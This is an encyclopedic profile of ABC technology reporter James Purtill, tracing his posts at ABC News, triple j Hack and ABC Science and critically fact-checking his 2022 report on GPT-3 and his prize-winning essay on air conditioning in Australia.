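# James Purtill: career and reporting at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation

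## His posts at the ABC: ABC News, triple j Hack and ABC Science

James Purtill is an Australian journalist who reports on technology for the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC), the country's public broadcaster. He worked for ABC News and for triple j Hack, a current affairs programme for young listeners, before joining ABC Science. He covers subjects including social media, artificial intelligence, solar panels and electric vehicles.

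This outline of his career comes from two sentences in *James Purtill* (2024), a short profile dated 26 April on the website of the Australian commentator John Menadue. The profile describes him as the ABC's "award-winning online technology reporter", summarises the range of his stories, and lists his earlier work as a reporter at triple j Hack and ABC News. It gives no dates for these posts. Outside publications often reuse a biography that the writer or employer supplied, so the profile is probably reliable about where he worked and less so about how good he is.

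### The three parts of the ABC

ABC News produces the broadcaster's general journalism. Its website has sections on subjects including politics, business, world affairs, sport, health, the environment and science, and runs long features alongside the day's news. It also publishes in Chinese, Indonesian and Tok Pisin, a language of Papua New Guinea.

Hack aims at a narrower audience, people aged 18 to 24. It airs on triple j, a radio station that the ABC founded in 1975, which plays alternative music to young listeners and carries no advertising because taxpayers fund it. At the start of 2004, triple j replaced a current affairs programme that had run from nine until midday with the half-hour Hack, at 5:30 on weekday afternoons. The programme mixes interviews and listeners' calls with reports from regional Australia. It is also available as a podcast, and its reporters write for the web. According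 to *tom tilley says farewell triple j*, on the trade site radioinfo, Tilley presented Hack for eight years and interviewed prime ministers from both sides of politics, but he was proudest of the programme's conversations about mental health.

ABC Science produces science and technology journalism for radio, podcasts and the web. A reporter there may write a story for the website and then discuss the same material on air. The feed of *The Science Show*, an ABC radio programme that has run for more than 50 years, also carries Lab Notes, a podcast of short episodes in which a presenter interviews a guest about one subject. The guest is often a researcher, but sometimes an ABC reporter. Jacinta Bowler explained NASA's Artemis II mission to the Moon, and Amy Briggs explained what happens to flights when a war closes airspace. Both episodes came with links to written stories.

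ABC News, triple j Hack and ABC Science overlap. Hack has its own news team but is part of the ABC News division and draws on its resources, and the ABC News website has its own science section. So "triple j Hack and ABC News" could mean that Purtill held two separate jobs, worked at two desks within one division, or filed for both during the same period. The order of the names doesn't show which came first.

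### What the dates establish

The earliest technology report identified here under Purtill's byline is dated 29 May 2022, almost two years before the profile appeared. It covers GPT-3, the text-generating model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. He may have begun reporting on technology well before that report.

No dated story has been found from his earlier posts at Hack and, before that, ABC News, so it is unclear how long he spent at each, what he covered, and whether any of it dealt with science or technology. Hack's audience and format are a poor guide to his own work. A youth programme has plenty of reasons to cover social media, for example, but other reporters may have done those stories.

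*Sprinklers made Australia green. But what happens when the water runs out?* (Purtill, 2026), published by the ABC on 31 January 2026, is a history of the garden sprinkler and the cities that came to depend on it. The byline reads "for ABC Long Read", a feature strand on the ABC News website, and gives no job title. The credits list him as the writer, with a separate editor and an illustrator.

Purtill first telephoned one of the article's main subjects, the retired inventor Bill Antel, the year before publication, and called him again as the summer of 2025–26 arrived. He visited two other irrigation entrepreneurs, Robert Hugall and Wally Edwards, and also spoke to a historian, a professor of sustainability and a former head of Western Australia's water utility. He writes in the first person and says that Edwards coached his school-age cricket team in 1995. The article is evidence that by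 2026 his work for the ABC included months-long features as well as reports on new technology.

Four weeks later, The Science Show's *The surprising history of the backyard sprinkler* (2026) listed him as its only guest and gave his job title as "technology reporter". The 11-minute Lab Notes episode, dated 26 February, covers the same inventors and the same worry about a drying climate as the feature, so the story went from web to audio, as other ABC reporters' stories do.

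That is the latest dated statement of his post that was found. He was probably still a technology reporter in late 2026, since nothing points to a move, but no page found confirms this.

### A broad beat among narrower ones

According to *James Purtill*, his stories range "from social media to solar panels, and artificial intelligence to electric vehicles". These four subjects need not be a complete list, and the sprinkler feature, which covers a household technology, plastic irrigation parts, fits none of them. The "online" in his title most likely refers to where his work appears, since solar panels and cars would be odd subjects for a reporter who covered only the internet.

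A general reader is likely to meet all four subjects at home, on the road or on a phone, but they call for quite different knowledge. A story about solar panels may depend on electricity prices and the grid, and one about a social media platform on its rules or its users' behaviour. Covering such a broad range leaves less room to specialise, which other posts at the ABC partly make up for.

The ABC had at least one other technology reporter in 2024. ABC News' *Ange Lavoipierre*, a staff page from around July of that year, lists Lavoipierre as "national technology reporter for ABC News". Lavoipierre also hosted and produced Schmeitgeist, a podcast on trends in technology and internet culture, and had earlier presented The Signal, the ABC's first daily news podcast. The newest story on the page was about criminals who advertised the sensitive data of almost 13 million Australians for $25,000.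 This suggests a division between a national news post that included cybercrime and internet culture and Purtill's post at ABC Science, which had room for energy and vehicles. But two job titles and one headline are thin evidence for a formal boundary, and either reporter could have covered social media.

ABC journalists move freely between programmes. Lavoipierre, for example, had filed for outlets ranging from Hack to Background Briefing in 15 years at the broadcaster. Purtill similarly moved from Hack and ABC News to a specialist post.

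In May 2026 the ABC made Cam Wilson its national AI reporter, a new post. Wilson covers only AI, which is one of four subjects in the description of Purtill's beat. A dedicated reporter can follow the industry from week to week, which is hard for someone who also covers batteries and electric cars. The new post alone doesn't show that Purtill wrote less about AI from then on, since the ABC had already had two technology reporters with overlapping subjects.

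### "Award-winning"

The profile does not name the award. The IT Journalism Awards, which honour Australian reporting on technology, do not include him in their published lists for 2011 to 2026. The award cannot be the 2025 UNSW Press Bragg Prize for Science Writing, given yearly for a short non-fiction piece for general readers, because the mention of an award was already in print in April 2024.

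Purtill may have won an earlier prize for something other than technology reporting, which a list of technology awards would not show. Hack reporters could win major awards, as Steve Cannane, its first presenter, did when he won a Walkley, one of Australia's leading journalism prizes, for a story on the programme. But no prize for Purtill's work at Hack or ABC News has turned up either, so the profile's description of him as "award-winning" has not been linked to a specific award.

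## Reporting on artificial intelligence and social media

Purtill's report on GPT-3 came out on 29 May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It is the only AI story found under his byline. *James Purtill* lists social media first among the subjects he covers, but no story by him on that subject has been found.

The ABC ran the report as *Danny's workmate is called GPT-3* (Purtill, 2022). RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, republished it the same day under the headline *Think you can spot content written on AI?* and labelled it analysis. Both headlines make the claim that readers had probably already read text by GPT-3 without knowing it. Purtill interviewed people who used the model, people who sold access to it and a few outside experts. He also tried the model himself.

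### The marketers and the tool makers

The report begins with Danny Mahoney, who ran Andro Media, a digital marketing company in Melbourne, and used an AI writing assistant to produce blog posts, reviews and company descriptions for clients. He estimated that it made the work about three times faster, even though he still had to check and edit the text, and he had cut his rates by half. If he charged by the piece and could find enough clients, he would have earned about one and a half times as much per hour, before paying for the software. This calculation relies on his own estimate of how much faster he worked.

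Sebastian Marks, whose company Moto Dynamics sold motorcycles and organised races in Perth, had gone further. He signed up for a writing assistant after seeing an ad, and a year later it produced nearly all the company's text, from staff biographies to business proposals, and he no longer used content agencies. Purtill quotes none of the agencies or writers who stood to lose from this. After ChatGPT appeared, the University of Queensland's *Let's chat about ChatGPT* asked the question they would have raised, whether such tools would take over a copywriter's drudge work or the whole job.

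Mahoney's assistant was ContentBot, whose co-founder Nick Duncan spoke to Purtill from Johannesburg. Ankur Pandey, co-founder of the rival LongShot AI, spoke from Mumbai and said his year-old product had 12,000 users. Neither company had built its own language model. Both paid OpenAI about six US cents for every 750 words from Davinci, the most popular version of GPT-3, and resold the service to their customers. This arrangement explains how dozens of small companies could launch similar products at once.

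Purtill also writes that GPT-3 was generating an average of 4.5 billion words a day in March 2021. That is about three million words a minute. At the Davinci price, that output would have cost customers about $360,000 a day, though some must have used cheaper versions.

Purtill wrongly attributes the boom in writing tools to OpenAI's decision in November 2021 to let any developer use GPT-3, although he dates the launch of dozens of these tools to early 2021. OpenAI did drop its waiting list that November, but developers had been getting access through the list since mid-2020, and OpenAI counted more than 300 applications built on the model by March 2021. Pandey's date in the report, "the fall of 2020", fits this timeline much better. The November decision probably made an existing boom bigger.

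### Student essays

Purtill then turns to tools that advertised to students, including Article Forge, whose makers claimed its essays could pass the plagiarism checkers used by schools and universities. Its chief executive, Alex Cardinell, told him demand had grown fivefold in two years. Cardinell had an obvious interest in claiming high growth, and a fivefold increase is hard to assess without knowing the initial demand.

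Lucinda McKnight, a curriculum expert at Deakin University, had less to gain commercially. She was certain that children were "very widely using these things, especially spinners on the internet". A spinner rewords an existing text so that a plagiarism checker won't match it to the original, whereas GPT-3 can write a new essay. Her statement is therefore good evidence that automated cheating in general was spreading, but weaker evidence that GPT-3 was.

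She thought schools should ask students to acknowledge AI as a source instead of punishing them for using it. Five weeks after Purtill's report, Mike Sharples and Rafael Pérez y Pérez (2022) described in *Original essays written in seconds*, an article for Times Higher Education, how a student could type a title and a few opening words into OpenAI's site and get an essay within seconds. They gave the same price of about six US cents for 750 words. Sharples (2022) soon took a similar view to hers in *New AI tools that can write student essays require educators to rethink*, arguing for teaching with the tools because detection would only feed an arms race between cheats and checkers.

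Doubts about detection software have persisted. An August 2026 story listed by AAP, the Australian news agency, warned that using it in universities could undermine academic integrity, and RNZ has carried an article about several New Zealand universities abandoning it.

### Purtill's own test

Purtill tried GPT-3, which OpenAI had recently opened to anyone with a guest login, and asked it for a news story about AI. The first of the three paragraphs it generated contained a claim that AI was "about to surpass human intelligence" and a message of thanks to the researchers responsible. The output had the tone of a news story but contained no event, named source or date.

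His second request was for something about the 2022 Australian election, held on 21 May, eight days before the report appeared. GPT-3 gave the date as 2 July and predicted a "close and hard-fought contest". The ABC version gives only the wrong date, but RNZ's version adds the correct one in brackets, a sensible change for readers outside Australia.

Australia held its 2016 federal election on 2 July, and GPT-3 most likely repeated that date because it appeared near the words "Australian election" in thousands of older pages. The model could not have learned the 2022 date, which the government announced in April that year, after OpenAI had gathered the training text. The example supports Purtill's conclusion that GPT-3 was "remarkably good at stringing sentences together" but unreliable on facts.

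Two requests are a small test, and checking the report's headline claim required testing whether readers can tell such text from human writing. OpenAI had already done this in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3. Tom Brown and colleagues showed people short news articles, some by journalists and some by the model, and asked which were which. Participants were right about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was about 86% for articles from a model that the researchers had deliberately made bad.

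Purtill doesn't mention this result. He instead quotes Mahoney, who thought that purely AI-written content was "very obvious" because it was wordy or made no sense. Both findings can be true, because Brown and colleagues tested articles of about 200 words, and GPT-3 tended to repeat or contradict itself in longer ones. Mahoney also edited his text before clients saw it, which would have removed many of the signs that a model had written it. Still, the experiment was better evidence for the headline than anything in his report, which relies mainly on the number of words.

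Just after the test, Purtill gives his least reliable statistic, that in November 2021 a third of the code on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work, was being written with Copilot, an AI coding tool. Copilot was then five months old and still in a limited preview, so it could hardly have produced a third of the site's code. Axios had reported GitHub's claim that October, which was that Copilot suggested about 30% of newly written code in some programming languages. When GitHub released the tool to everyone in June 2022, it put the share at nearly 40% in popular languages such as Python, but only in files where the programmer had switched Copilot on. Purtill omits these limits and names no source for his figure.

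Purtill attributes his main forecast to Gartner, a consulting firm, which predicted that generative AI would account for 10% of all data produced by 2025, up from less than 1%. This is hard to check even now, because "all data" could include security videos and sensor logs as well as the web pages and images that Purtill lists. In the same passage, Anthony Mullen, Gartner's research director for AI, more modestly predicted that for a while people would mostly use AI to assist with part of a job, and the value of their work would shift from craft to ideas.

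### How the model works

In the report, Purtill correctly explains that GPT-3 works by predicting the next word. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could follow. The software picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An essay takes many hundreds of these steps. Physics World, explaining ChatGPT, compares the process to a slot machine with a probability attached to each possible next word.

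The model gets its probabilities from training. A computer feeds it a human-written passage, checks how much probability it gave to the word that came next, and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make that word more likely. After billions of these adjustments, the model has learned grammar, style and many facts, because all of these help it predict the next word. But training rewards likely continuations whether or not they are true, so a model can produce a confident sentence that gives the wrong date for an election.

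Purtill uses the simpler example of a computer that learns from pictures tagged "dog" or "not dog". The example works for image recognition but leaves out what made GPT-3 possible. Someone has to tag the pictures, but a model learning to predict the next word needs no tags because the text already contains that word. OpenAI could therefore train GPT-3 on a large part of the public web.

The Transformer is the design of the network that makes these predictions. Purtill compares it to a supercharged version of a phone's auto-complete, which is a fair description of its output but leaves out its main advance, a mechanism called attention. To continue the sentence "The motorcycle wouldn't fit in the van because it was too" with "long", a model has to connect "it" to the motorcycle, several words back. Attention lets the network calculate how relevant each earlier word is to the current one and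 draw most heavily on the relevant ones. Older networks read a sentence one word at a time and tended to lose track of distant earlier words. A Transformer can also process all the words of a training passage at once, which makes it practical to train on far more text.

Purtill correctly reports that Google researchers published the Transformer design in 2017 and tested it on translation, but his account of what followed is less accurate. He writes that Jeremy Howard, an Australian entrepreneur and data scientist, proposed feeding the Transformer a large amount of text to see what would happen. He also quotes Alan Thompson, an AI consultant, as saying that OpenAI "took Professor Jeremy Howard's advice" in 2018.

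Howard made a real contribution, but with an older kind of network than the Transformer. In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (2018), he and Sebastian Ruder trained a network that processes text word by word to predict text from Wikipedia. They then trained it further on a particular task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Because of the general training, 100 labelled examples could be enough for their method to match a model trained from scratch on far more.

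Later that year, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI used the same two stages for the first GPT, training a Transformer on more than 7,000 unpublished books. Their paper cites Howard and Ruder among the closest earlier work, along with a 2015 method from Google that also trained a model on general text first. Howard therefore helped to establish the two-stage method, which OpenAI combined with Google's Transformer. The papers don't show whether he advised OpenAI in person.

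Thompson also told Purtill that the OpenAI team watched the first GPT complete sentences "seemingly out of nowhere". But Radford and colleagues were mostly interested in how the model performed on tasks such as answering questions and judging whether one sentence followed from another. It beat the best earlier results on nine of the twelve tasks. Fluent writing became the main attraction with its successors. GPT-3 had 175 billion adjustable numbers, against about 117 million in the first GPT, and could take on a new task from a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. Purtill's explanation omits this flexibility, which let one model serve a marketing agency, a motorcycle dealer and a student.

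Purtill writes that beyond a certain point "we don't know" how the model forms its sentences, and that knowing the internal process is impossible. The first statement was fair in 2022, but the second is too strong, since researchers could inspect every number and step of the calculation. They lacked a good explanation of why those steps produced a particular sentence, and some were already working on one.

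Thompson is the only person in the article who explains how the technology works. On his website, which hosts a copy of the article, he promotes an AI newsletter and calls himself "a world expert in artificial intelligence". He also recorded an interview about AI at the ABC's studios in August 2021, so the broadcaster already knew him as a commentator. He still describes the Transformer well, as a statistical guesser. But Purtill also interviewed Howard, who had done some of the research himself, and quotes him only on how little Australians care about professors of AI compared with football.

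### Artificial general intelligence

The reliance on Thompson matters most at the end of the report, where Purtill moves from writing tools to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as AI that can understand or learn any intellectual task that a human can. He raises the subject because of Gato, a model from Google's DeepMind that could play video games, caption images and control a robot arm. He writes that DeepMind had released Gato "this week", but it had come out on 12 May, more than two weeks earlier. He adds that its makers saw it as a precursor to AGI.

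Thompson told Purtill that "we used to say" AGI would arrive in about 2045, but that he was now "seeing the beginnings" of it. It isn't clear who "we" were. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at every task by about 2061. Many of those researchers would have thought Thompson far too hasty, but Purtill quotes nobody who disagreed with him. Purtill does hedge in his own voice, writing that "in theory, potentially" an AGI could replace any human occupation.

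Thompson's sense of how fast AI was advancing has held up better than the sourcing. GPT-4, which Purtill expected "within months", arrived in March 2023. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we are now, like, in the singularity", a term for the point at which AI begins to improve itself beyond human control or understanding. According to the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), experts there disagreed, saying that AI could not yet learn on the run or make itself smarter. Altman's claim was much bigger than the one Thompson had made four years earlier.

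## Reporting on energy, vehicles and household technology

The only prize identified for Purtill's work is for his essay "Air conditioning quietly changed Australian life in just a few decades". It traces how cooled air became normal in Australian homes, offices and cars, then describes the electricity it uses and the greenhouse gases it produces. *James Purtill* lists solar panels and electric vehicles among his subjects, but no story by him on either, or on batteries, has been found, so the essay is the best available guide to how he covers energy and vehicles.

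The essay was first published sometime between late 2023 and 30 January 2025. It mentions an international agreement of late 2023, and WillyWeather, an Australian forecasting site that carries ABC stories, had a copy online by the later date. That copy is credited only to "ABC". The attribution to Purtill comes from the prize announcement, which gives his name with the title.

### A social history from an industry report

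Purtill's main source is Cold Hard Facts, a report on refrigeration and air conditioning that appears most years on the website of the federal climate and energy department. The consultancy Expert Group compiles it, and Purtill concedes that hardly anyone outside the industry reads it. He uses its tables to date the spread of air conditioning in Australia. About 35% of homes had it in 1999, and 70% did by 2010. Installations rose more than fourfold, from 330,000 in 2000 to 1.5 million in 2022, while the population grew by a little over a third.

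The share of homes with air conditioning is a better measure of how quickly Australians took it up than the number of units installed each year. Installations can keep rising long after most homes have a unit, because people cool more rooms and replace old units. Purtill puts the national total at about 18 million units, 12 times the 1.5 million installed in 2022. Household units often last about 12 years, so many of those installed in 2022 were probably replacements.

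An older column, *Comfort creep* (Green, 2012), supports the 70% figure. Green reported that two in three Australian homes had air conditioners, up from almost none four decades earlier. He quoted Yolande Strengers, a researcher at RMIT University in Melbourne, as saying that people were using them more often and in more rooms.

Purtill uses anecdotes to cover the decades before the tables begin. When Queen Elizabeth II toured Australia in 1954, people usually cooled a car with the "four and 60", four windows down at 60 miles an hour. A Melbourne taxi driver turned mechanic fitted early American air conditioners to her British-made cars, and newspapers called the units "special equipment". ICI House, a 20-storey glass and steel tower that Purtill calls the country's first skyscraper, was built in Melbourne later that decade. Alan Pears, a sustainability expert at RMIT, told him that neither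 ICI House nor the high-rise districts that followed could have existed without air conditioning. The claim is convincing for sealed glass towers, which trap heat, but people had built tall masonry offices with opening windows long before.

### Houses, commutes and comfort

Into the 1980s, most Australian houses had long eaves to shade the windows and verandahs to catch the breeze. According to Purtill, builders turned away from these designs when cheap split-system air conditioners arrived in the 1990s. A split system has an indoor wall unit connected by pipes to an outdoor unit, so it is easy to add to a finished house. Sam Ringwaldt, chief executive of the air conditioning company Conry Tech, said the technology had made designers and architects "quite lazy", since enough cooling could make even a box in the desert comfortable.

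Green had made a similar point in 2012, when he wrote that many houses no longer had eaves or cross ventilation. Both writers noticed the change, but that doesn't show what caused it. Houses were getting bigger and blocks of land smaller over the same period, which also left less room for eaves and verandahs. Air conditioning probably let the change continue by making it bearable, but Purtill has no figures to separate its effect from the other causes.

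He offers less evidence for his argument about commuting. He writes that air conditioning made the hotter inland suburbs habitable and longer drives tolerable, and that it was standard in new cars by the 1990s. He quotes nobody on this and gives no commuting times. Cheap land and new roads would have drawn people to the outer suburbs anyway, and cooler cars may have affected how they felt about the drive more than its length.

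The passage on comfort has better support. Pears told Purtill that people who designed building codes used to assume householders would put up with 26 to 28 degrees before turning on cooling, and that many now turn it on well below that. If so, air conditioning creates some of its own demand, because people who spend their days in cooled rooms find warm ones harder to bear. The British sociologist Elizabeth Shove had made a similar argument in *Comfort, Cleanliness and Convenience* (2003). Purtill cites no survey of thermostat settings, so the size of the shift is unclear.

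The biggest omission from this social history is health. Alan Barreca and colleagues found in 2016 that the effect of very hot days on deaths in the United States fell by about three-quarters during the twentieth century, and that home air conditioning accounted for nearly all of the decline. Purtill treats cooling almost entirely as a matter of comfort and convenience, but it can keep an old person in a brick flat alive during a heatwave. This omission matters when he goes on to assess the environmental harm.

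### The cooling cycle and the power grid

An air conditioner repeatedly boils and condenses a chemical called a refrigerant in a closed loop. Purtill describes half of the loop. Warm room air flows over a cold coil, and the liquid refrigerant inside absorbs heat from the air as it turns into gas. A compressor then squeezes the gas so that it can become liquid again, which takes a lot of electricity.

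He does not explain where the heat goes. Compression makes the gas hotter than the outdoor air, even on a 40-degree day, so the gas releases the room's heat at the outdoor coil and condenses. The liquid then passes through a narrow valve, which lowers its pressure and temperature, and returns to the indoor coil. On hotter days, the air conditioner needs more power to move the heat outside, and more people are running one.

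Most split systems sold in Australia can also run in reverse to heat a room in winter, usually with much less energy than a gas or plain electric heater. Some of the electricity air conditioners use therefore replaces a dirtier form of heating. Purtill doesn't mention this, although he includes heat pumps in his total of 18 million.

Purtill is right that the basic method of air conditioning is more than a century old. According to the International Energy Agency's *New podcast episode explores how the invention of air conditioning*, the first air conditioner controlled humidity at a New York printing plant at the turn of the twentieth century.

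Several of Purtill's statements about electricity are too broad. He writes that refrigeration and air conditioning use a quarter of all energy generated in Australia. He must mean electricity, which is only about a fifth of the energy Australians consume once petrol, diesel and gas are included. He also attributes about 12% of national greenhouse emissions to air conditioning alone, but that figure most likely covers refrigeration as well. Power generation produces roughly a third of Australia's emissions, so the quarter of electricity used for refrigeration and air conditioning accounts for about 8%. Escaping refrigerant gases would add perhaps two percentage points.

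Purtill also writes that on the hottest days the grid serves air conditioning "almost exclusively". As evidence, he says that air conditioning makes up 90% of household electricity use in Brisbane at peak times, but he names no source. The figure may be right for a house with ducted cooling, but it looks high for a whole city because people also cook during the early evening peak. Even if it is right, it covers only households, and factories, trains and street lights draw on the same grid. He also leaves out rooftop solar, which is surprising for a reporter who covers solar panels. Panels on about a third of Australian houses supply much of the power for cooling in the early afternoon, and the strain on the grid comes later, when the sun is low and the houses are still hot.

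### 250 air conditioners a second

The essay's largest error comes from a quotation. Ringwaldt told Purtill that the world was installing about 250 air conditioners every second and would continue to do so until 2050. Purtill calculated that this equalled Australia's entire stock of 18 million every 20 hours. His arithmetic is correct, because 250 a second is 900,000 an hour. But the same rate would mean about 7.9 billion air conditioners a year, nearly one for every person on Earth.

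The IEA puts the number of air conditioners in use worldwide at more than 1.5 billion. At Ringwaldt's rate, installers would fit that many in about ten weeks. Purtill's own Australian figures also cast doubt on that rate, since 1.5 million installations in 2022 is one for every 17 people, even in a hot and wealthy country.

Purtill cites an IEA forecast, published in *The Future of Cooling* (2018), that energy demand from air conditioners will triple by 2050. A better figure was easy to find in the same report, which projected that the number of units in buildings would grow from 1.6 billion to 5.6 billion by 2050 and described this as ten sales every second for 30 years. Ringwaldt's number is 25 times that rate. At ten a second, the world would take about three weeks to install as many units as Australia has, which is still a striking comparison.

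Ringwaldt may have meant 250 a minute. That would be about 131 million a year, close to the average yearly growth in the IEA's projection. The copy on WillyWeather has no correction, and none has been found elsewhere.

The mistake doesn't undo Ringwaldt's argument that hot countries such as India, Indonesia and Brazil are buying air conditioners because they are getting hotter, and that the extra electricity adds to the warming. That effect depends on how countries generate their power, and Purtill acknowledges this by noting that most of the world's electricity still comes from fossil fuels. He adds that more than 60 countries signed the Global Cooling Pledge in late 2023, promising to cut emissions from cooling and make the machines more efficient, and that Australia declined to join.

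### Escaping refrigerant

Purtill ends the essay with the gas inside air conditioners, which harms the climate only if it leaks or someone releases it. He writes that a standard wall-mounted split system may contain about 1.7 kilograms of HCFC-22, a gas "hundreds of times more potent than CO2". That amount has the warming effect of a few tonnes of carbon dioxide, he writes.

These two statements don't agree, because a multiplier in the hundreds would make 1.7 kilograms of the gas equivalent to less than 1.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put the warming effect of HCFC-22 over a century at 1,760 times that of carbon dioxide in its 2013 assessment, and at 1,960 times in 2021. The gas in one unit is therefore equivalent to between 3 and 3.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so Purtill's "few tonnes" is right and his "hundreds" is too low.

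"Hundreds" would be correct for R-32, the refrigerant in most new household split systems, which is about 675 times as potent as carbon dioxide. HCFC-22 also damages the ozone layer, and Australia banned imports of most new equipment containing it in 2010. His "standard" unit is therefore an old one, but old units are the relevant ones here because they will be scrapped next.

State and federal laws require whoever scraps an air conditioner to have its gas collected and destroyed. Graeme Dewerson, principal consultant at Expert Group, told Purtill that this happens only about 20% of the time. Mark Mitchell, managing director of the air conditioning company SuperCool, who has worked in the trade for four decades, called the situation "terrible" and blamed parts of the industry for not cooperating. His complaint carries some weight because he was criticising his own industry. The 20% figure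 is harder to assess, because Dewerson's firm also compiles Cold Hard Facts and Purtill quotes no regulator or scrap dealer who might dispute it.

Purtill puts the resulting emissions at roughly 7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and attributes them to the "hundreds of thousands" of air conditioners that people scrap. If each unit holds gas equivalent to about three tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a fifth of the gas is captured, nearly three million units would have to be scrapped to release that much. The number would be lower if some were large commercial systems, which hold more gas, but the total probably still includes other sources, such as leaks from working machines or commercial refrigerators.

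His comparison with cars has a similar problem. He equates the 7 million tonnes with the yearly emissions of 1.6 million petrol cars, or about 4.4 tonnes per car, which is close to the usual American figure. Earlier in the essay he equates 12% of Australia's emissions with the country's 20 million cars, utes and vans, or about 2.7 tonnes per vehicle. At that rate, the escaping gas equals the yearly emissions of about 2.6 million vehicles, so Purtill understates his case.

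Almost all of these problems arise where Purtill converts a technical figure into something easier to picture. The corrections don't change his main point, that Australians took up air conditioning very quickly and mostly ignore the gas inside it. But three of his four interviewees worked in or for the industry, and an independent energy analyst would probably have caught the error in the figure of 250 a second.

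### The 2025 Bragg Prize

On 6 November 2025 the essay earned Purtill one of two runner-up awards in the UNSW Press Bragg Prize for Science Writing. His profile had described him as "award-winning" 18 months earlier. Purtill and the other runner-up, Angus Dalton, each received $1,500, according to *Journey down the rabbit hole of PhD acknowledgements*, Menezes's (2025) report for the University of New South Wales. The winner, Tabitha Carvan, received $7,000 for an essay on the acknowledgements in scientists' doctoral theses. Merlin Crossley, one of the judges, praised her essay for showing "the humanity in science". No judge's comment on Purtill's essay has been found.

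Menezes writes that Carvan's essay would appear in the anthology *The Best Australian Science Writing 2025* alongside "the 39 shortlisted pieces", but Books+Publishing's *Carvan wins 2025 Bragg Prize for Science Writing* (2025) lists six shortlisted pieces. Six is almost certainly right. The previous year's shortlist, in Books+Publishing's *UNSW Press Bragg Prize for Science Writing 2024 shortlist announced* (2024), also had six. The bookseller's description in Readings' *The Best Australian Science Writing 2025* mentions the shortlisted entries as one part of the collection, so Menezes' 39 was probably the number of other pieces in the book.

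Purtill's essay was therefore among the top three of six finalists and appeared in the anthology with the rest of the shortlist. Tegan Taylor, one of the book's two editors, was his colleague at the ABC, where she was the health and science reporter. It is unclear whether she and her co-editor, Zoe Kean, corrected the figure of 250 a second before reprinting the essay.
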